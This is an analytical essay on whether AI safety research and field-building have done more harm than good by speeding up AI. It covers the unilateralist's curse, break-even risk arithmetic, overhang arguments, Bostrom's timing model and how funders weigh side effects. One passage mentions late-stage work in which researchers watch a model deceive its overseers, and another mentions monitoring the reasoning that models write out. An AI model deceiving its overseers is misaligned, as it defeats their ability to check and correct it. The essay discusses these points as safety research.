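Even careful groups can do harm if each of them decides alone. Nick Bostrom and two other Oxford philosophers, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, named this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten groups could each publish a dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is:

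1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The group that publishes will usually be the one that most underestimated the danger. It may be no more reckless than the others, but it should have treated their restraint as evidence. Suppose three groups are each right 80% of the time and start out thinking a release is equally likely to be harmful or safe. If two conclude that it is harmful and the third that it is safe, the odds of harm are:

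(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4 to 1

The third group should put the chance of harm at 80%, even though its own analysis favored release. It would do better to ask the others for their reasons before publishing, as Connor Leahy did when people from MIRI talked him out of releasing his copy of GPT-2.

A group's restraint is weaker evidence that a release would be dangerous when the group has other reasons for holding back. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, so EleutherAI could learn little from its decision to keep the model private about whether an open version would be dangerous. Groups that share friends and read the same essays are also likely to make the same mistakes, so agreement among three of them may be little stronger as evidence than the opinion of one.

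Giving everyone a veto, as Conjecture does before it makes a private project public, creates the opposite problem. If each of a project's ten members has a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless result, they will block it about 40% of the time.

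## How to weigh harms against research output

Two people can agree that an organization made advanced AI arrive two weeks sooner and still disagree about whether it did more harm than good, because they may put different values on those two weeks or on the organization's research. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on each value.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20%, and one more year of preparation would reduce it to 18%. If every week of that year is equally useful, then:

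added risk = years of acceleration × 2 percentage points

Two weeks of acceleration adds about 0.08 percentage points of risk, and a full year adds 2. The organization reduces risk overall if its research lowers the risk by more than the acceleration raises it. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how much a year of preparation reduces the risk. Even 0.08 points is a serious harm. If the catastrophe is human extinction, it amounts to more than six million expected deaths among people now alive.

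The added risk, in percentage points, changes a lot with both inputs:

| Value of an extra year | 3 days sooner | 2 weeks sooner | 4 months sooner | 1 year sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| 2 points | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 10 points | 0.08 | 0.4 | 3 | 10 |

Paul Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models caused about three days of acceleration, and the range for ChatGPT's launch goes up to four months. If a year of acceleration adds 2 points of risk, an organization whose research cut the risk by 0.1 points has outweighed two weeks of acceleration, but not if a year adds 10 points. If a year adds only 0.2 points, the same research outweighs even four months. If others would soon have done three-quarters of that research, its benefit shrinks to 0.025 points, which no longer outweighs two weeks at 2 points a year.

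The value of a year of preparation depends partly on how dangerous AI is. If the year removes a tenth of the remaining risk, it is worth 2 percentage points to someone who puts the risk at 20% and 8 to someone who puts it at 80%. A pessimist who thinks current safety research is useless may still value the year, but only as time to negotiate a ban.

Under some assumptions, the break-even point doesn't depend on the value of a year. Suppose that preparation consists entirely of safety research, and that an organization did 1% of the field's useful research for five years. It has contributed a twentieth of a year of the field's work, or about 18 days, so it breaks even at about 18 days of acceleration, whether a year is worth 2 points or 10. If half of a year's value comes from other things, such as new laws, the organization breaks even at about nine days.

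The harm from speeding up AI by a week depends on which week of safety work is lost. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano says that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did not do major harm, partly because so little work on reducing AI risk was happening per week in 2018. If a spillover moves every later system forward by the same amount, the field loses a week from that quiet period and still has as much time to work with the most dangerous systems. A spillover that speeds up the final stretch does much more harm, because thousands of people may by then be working on the problem with models in which they can observe what goes wrong.

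### Whether slower progress now means faster progress later

Christiano also questions whether acceleration adds as much risk as it seems. He argues that without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and companies would have spent less at first and then raised their spending abruptly once they noticed what the models could do. He would much rather the first AI able to transform the world cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a company that has spent only $1 billion can still scale up tenfold quickly. He thinks these effects "claw back most of the benefits" of avoiding RLHF.

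This overhang argument depends on his belief that most effective safety work will happen close to the danger, when researchers can watch a model deceive its overseers instead of guessing how it might. If he is right, the length of that late period matters more than the date it ends.

Suppose a spillover made dangerous AI arrive a year sooner but lengthened the late period from 12 months to 18. Safety researchers would lose 18 ordinary months and gain six late ones, so the spillover would help them if a late month were worth more than three ordinary months. That is plausible if Christiano is right about when useful work happens, but it is hard to show that an early spillover lengthens the late period at all.

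*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) similarly argues that publishing what models can do significantly reduces risk, even if it attracts investment. It describes low investment and poor understanding as "dry tinder", because money will rush in when the incentives grow. METR could use the same argument to defend its time-horizon graph.

*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* expresses fairly little concern about improvements to AI agents built from language models. A commenter on the post agreed that sharing information was good overall but doubted that better agents would help safety. He or she expected companies to train agents with reinforcement learning on whole tasks, rather than build them from simple steps that people could follow. Companies have since relied heavily on such training, so the doubt looks justified, although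 models still write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language.

Richard Ngo thinks the overhang argument did a lot of damage. In *What just happened?*, he starts from the simplest view of progress, that doing something earlier lets people do more later. Christiano himself had argued that AI would gradually speed up its own development, which means early advances compound. An overhang can outweigh this only if something else holds progress back later. But because of a habit Ngo calls the "bottleneck of the gaps", safety researchers found reasons to speed up almost every input, which left little to limit progress.

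The best remaining candidate was the supply of chips. Ngo recalls Sam Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster algorithmic progress would make a surplus of computing power less dangerous. Ngo later learned that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would enlarge the surplus. Ngo had taken the argument seriously, but now thinks Altman was lying about his motives.

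AI safety researchers now also take seriously the possibility that AI could improve its own software very quickly without more chips. Ngo doesn't expect this, but points out that the possibility undermines the old defense. If existing chips are enough for an explosion in capabilities, a shortage of new ones won't slow the last stage much.

One of his readers replied that even an explosion in software would go more slowly on fewer chips, so an early start would still be better. Another answered that the timing was about as bad as possible, because AI may start improving itself just as spending on chips is growing fastest. A third, who had once found the argument extremely convincing, saw recent events as reasonable evidence against it. Even Sam Marks of Anthropic, who defends most of Christiano's reasoning about RLHF, said that in retrospect the overhang arguments were bad or half-baked.

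The overhang argument works best for things that can happen only once. For example, the more language models surprised the public in 2022, the less they could surprise it in 2024. The argument works badly for algorithms, which make the next algorithms easier to find, and for chip factories, which keep producing. ChatGPT's launch used up some of the public's surprise but also started a boom in chip spending, so it may have replaced one overhang with another. A moderate discount seems fair. If the overhang effect cancels half the harm, two weeks of acceleration adds 0.04 points instead of 0.08. Acceleration would be good for safety only if the effect outweighed the harm, and Christiano claimed only that it canceled "most" of the harm from RLHF.

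### The cost of waiting

Delay has a downside even if it makes AI safer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with heart disease deciding whether to have risky surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the aging that kill most of them. Bostrom considers only the interests of people already alive.

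In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years more. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If successful AI gave people only 20 extra years, the threshold would fall to 33%.

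The 97% figure comes from comparing launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually a few years at most. The best wait is short if safety improves very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, and often short if it improves very slowly, because waiting achieves so little. A longer wait is better for people who care less about the distant future, unless they expect life after superintelligence to be much better than life now.

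The case for or against a small acceleration depends heavily on the death rate in his timing model. The model assumes that about one person in 40 dies each year before launch. This constant rate gives the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the next few years. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, four-fifths of the people who die during a year's wait would have survived an immediate launch, so the wait deprives 2% of the population of the chance of a very long life. That equals the 2 points of safety in the break-even example, so acceleration would be roughly neutral for people now alive. But the 170,000 daily deaths come to 62 million a year, or about one person in 130. At that rate, a year's wait deprives only 0.6% of the population of that chance, and the gain in safety is more than three times as large.

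Bostrom separates the time before AI reaches human level from the time after. He expects safety research to advance fastest in the first months after such a system exists, because researchers can then test the actual system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach human level quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. An organization that sped up the first stage might therefore have done good, but only if somebody does pause, and competing companies may not. Anthropic's six-week training delay is one of the few voluntary pauses so far, and it postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

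The case for speed is much weaker if future generations count. Extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a delay of a few decades would harm them comparatively little. Bostrom made this argument in 2003, showing that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's new paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as a case for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the discussion of the paper predicted that people would quote it that way whatever its caveats. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse counting only existing people, all things considered, but that a fuller moral view might give their interests some weight.

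Safety research can also make companies launch sooner. Suppose a company will launch once it thinks the risk is down to 5%. A technique that halves the risk may lead it to launch years earlier at the same 5%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish developers should accept larger gambles than is best for humanity, and concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. The break-even calculation should credit research only with the reduction in risk that remains after companies have reacted to it.

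### What counts as output

Papers are the easiest output to count, but a paper nobody uses doesn't reduce risk. A method that companies adopt is better evidence of influence, though adoption is also why RLHF counts as both a benefit and a harm. Laws and public understanding could matter more than either, but they have many causes, and a safety organization can rarely show what would have happened without its work. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* claimed that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research. If so, comparing spillovers with papers leaves out most of the benefit.

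Some funders care most about trained people. Asya Bergal works on the team at Coefficient Giving that tries to bring more talent into work on global catastrophes, now mostly AI. She wrote in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that the team gave away over $150 million in 2025. She argues that a person who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on the problem nearly doubles their lifetime impact. She thinks many recent hires at Apollo, METR, Epoch and similar organizations would do more good by starting or helping lead groups that recruit and train others.

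Bergal's evidence includes a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on such risks or seemed likely to. About 60% named a program or organization that her team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. A quarter mentioned a university group, 11% mentioned Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, and 4% mentioned Bostrom's. Bergal also asked some people individually how they came to their work. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo told her that somebody handed him Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. Altman was praising the same book that year as he prepared to propose OpenAI, so anyone who holds Bostrom partly responsible for OpenAI should also give him part of the credit for Apollo.

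The survey shows that these programs influence people, but it doesn't show whether the influence is good. It relied on respondents' memories, and a funder chose the respondents partly because it valued their work. Some worked at AI companies. One of the people Bergal asked individually had gone from Harvard's AI safety group to OpenAI. Whether that career counts as output or as a capability spillover depends on what the person does there. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* uses similar survey results to argue that the field would have grown much less without deliberate recruitment. 80,000 Hours has an interest in that conclusion, since a fifth of Bergal's respondents named it as a major influence.

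Marks asked most directly for an account of the benefits. In his reply to Ngo's *What just happened?*, he wrote that he would probably have made the same choices as Christiano, and that if those choices made things worse, he should rethink his own career. But he didn't think Ngo had shown that they did. He argued that many of the faults that make AI a bad product are failures of alignment, so almost any success in fixing them will also help companies sell it. Showing that safety work had commercial value is therefore, in his words, "far from decisive".

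Marks listed some ways things could have gone worse. Today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They usually write out something like their reasoning in text that people can monitor, and they are of some use on tasks with no checkable answer, including AI safety research. Safety researchers don't deserve all the credit for these advantages. Readable reasoning comes largely from building AI out of language models, and companies have a commercial reason to avoid selling products that attack their customers.

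One of Ngo's readers used that last point to argue that commercially useful safety work is probably worse than useless, because companies will eventually fix the problems their customers notice. Fixing them sooner gains little and speeds up the next model. The research that only safety organizations would do is on problems that are hard to see and unprofitable to solve. Someone replied that a company may want to fix a problem long before the world is willing to wait for the fix, so early work can still matter. Both points seem right, which suggests discounting the benefits of a technique like RLHF more heavily than those of a study no company would pay for.

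### Charging the labs to field-building

In the argument over Bergal's essay, a critic raised what may be the largest harm to count. The critic said that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, results of earlier efforts to build a community around existential risk. If these companies count, the critic argued, those efforts have probably been strongly net negative.

Oliver Habryka thought that was plausible but not obvious. He had written in 2023 that he would feel better about a world in which none of the three companies existed, though he was quite uncertain. In 2026 he answered that anyone who attributes all the labs to field-building has to count its benefits as broadly. He said field-building had given the world people with a long public record of worrying about AI for unselfish reasons, and a source of ideas about what to do. He thought these benefits might outweigh the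 acceleration. Bergal agreed and added that without the movement the world would be facing the same risks with less understanding of them. She doubted that a slower start would have given people much more useful time.

Even when harms and benefits are both counted broadly, their relative size depends on when others would have pursued AGI without the movement. If large companies would have done so by the early 2020s anyway, the movement deserves little blame for the labs and a lot of credit for the people who now work on AI risk. If nobody else would have tried for another decade, the blame is far larger, and much of the credit is for helping to manage a problem the movement had brought forward. The evidence on the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI is consistent with both views, so a confident total in either direction isn't justified.

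More practically, Habryka distinguished between kinds of field-building. He expects programs to do harm if they steer people into jobs that reward them for building stronger AI or gaining power, and to do good if they put people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. A funder can apply that distinction to its next grant without settling who was responsible for OpenAI.

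### Judging people instead of totals

Ngo doubts that anyone can reliably weigh harms against research output. He compares arguments about small differences in impact to those of an investor who admits the market is in a bubble but promises to sell before it drops. The investor's success depends on what other investors do, and many of them are reasoning the same way. In *What just happened?*, he proposes judging people by conduct that outsiders can observe.

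Ngo wants people to state in advance which beliefs a decision depends on, and to admit publicly when one turns out to be false or no longer matters to them. He writes that if Dario Amodei had publicly stated an intention not to push the frontier, others could have held Anthropic to it when the company changed course. He also asks influential people for honest retrospectives. He gives Christiano some credit for writing one about RLHF but finds it defensive, and says that Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky and most of the field's other influential figures have written nothing similar. He thinks people who want to improve the world should sometimes give up money, prestige or power, and that criticizing powerful people is better evidence of integrity than donating to charity or being vegan.

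In the comments he went further, saying he would like the community to treat any appeal to a very hard-to-evaluate counterfactual as a rationalization unless the person making it has already shown a lot of integrity. His example was someone who would clearly speak out if their employer behaved badly.

One reader objected that this avoids the question Ngo raised. The reader argued that most of the people Ngo criticizes agree that acceleration is bad in itself but think other effects of their work outweigh it, so showing that they reasoned badly requires estimating how large those effects were. The reader accepted that rationalization is common but saw no great alternative to earnestly trying to make these estimates, and thought strict norms would rule out too much good work. Ngo replied that the field has driven a big share of capabilities progress while producing little meaningful progress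 on alignment. He said that people who cannot find a better strategy should go and sit on a beach.

Ngo's tests can also penalize openness. He writes mostly about Christiano because Christiano recorded his reasoning in enough detail for a critic to check it a decade later. People who had as much influence but wrote little down receive less criticism. If this became the standard way of judging people, a cautious researcher might publish less.

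Sincerity is also hard to judge. Ngo says that Altman's voice and manner signal great earnestness, which was one reason he believed Altman for so long. Sacrifice is harder to fake, but some sincere people never get the chance to make one, and a sacrifice can later benefit the person who made it. One commenter told Ngo that his contrarian essays had probably earned him more respect than his job at OpenAI did. Ngo acknowledged that the prestige and money he got from OpenAI should make readers more skeptical of him and the strategies he recommends.

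Ngo's approach is most useful for deciding whose estimates to believe. An organization that says what would change its mind, and later reports that it was wrong, deserves more trust when it claims that its benefits exceed its harms. But an honest organization can still speed up AI by months, and a funder choosing between two honest groups needs some idea of how large each effect is.

### How funders have treated possible harm

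One participant in the discussion of Ngo's essay asked for numbers "instead of just vibes" on the harm from speeding up the AI race. No large AI safety funder seems to have published such numbers for its grants. Michaël Trazzi made an estimate for EleutherAI, using the GPT-3 paper as the unit, but he did so as an individual in a forum comment.

Open Philanthropy made an unusual check in 2023 before paying for new tests of what language-model agents could do. The staff member in charge thought acceleration was harmful, other things being equal, but better measurements were worth it. To guard against the unilateralist's curse, she asked 47 relatively senior people who had worked full time on existential risk from AI for several years. Thirty answered, and 25 were positive about the program.

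This was a sensible precaution that took little effort, but the support was weaker than 25 out of 30 suggests. If everyone who didn't answer had been opposed, the majority would have been only 25 to 22. The respondents also came from one small field, so their agreement counts for less than it seems. And the survey asked only whether the effect would be good or bad, so the answers give little indication of how large it might be.

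Bergal's essay is more typical. An appendix to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* lists ways her team's work could do harm, such as misrepresenting ideas to the public or giving power to people who make the field worse. It mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and donor whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023. It doesn't mention speeding up AI, although she discussed that when the critic raised it. Bergal judges that the benefits have substantially outweighed the harms, but she calls this her intuition, gives no figures, and invites people who disagree to talk to her in person. Even if her judgment is right, this is weak support for a program that spends $150 million a year.

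80,000 Hours, which recommends jobs rather than grants, has faced the same problem. After ChatGPT's launch, a critic complained that its job board listed software engineering, product management and IT support positions at OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to help with the world's most pressing problems. The charity removed one engineering job because it looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement. It kept most of the others, and the critic objected that applicants still got no warning about the companies' records.

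Charity evaluators in other fields put numbers on side effects, but they sometimes make mistakes even with better data. In 2018 GiveWell, which recommends global health and poverty charities, slightly lowered its estimate for cash transfers because they might leave neighbors who received nothing worse off. A large randomized trial in Kenya then found that the neighbors gained. Partly for that reason, GiveWell raised its estimate for the program in 2024 to three or four times the earlier figure. It had been wrong about whether the side effect was good or bad, even though researchers could test this by giving money to some villages and not others.
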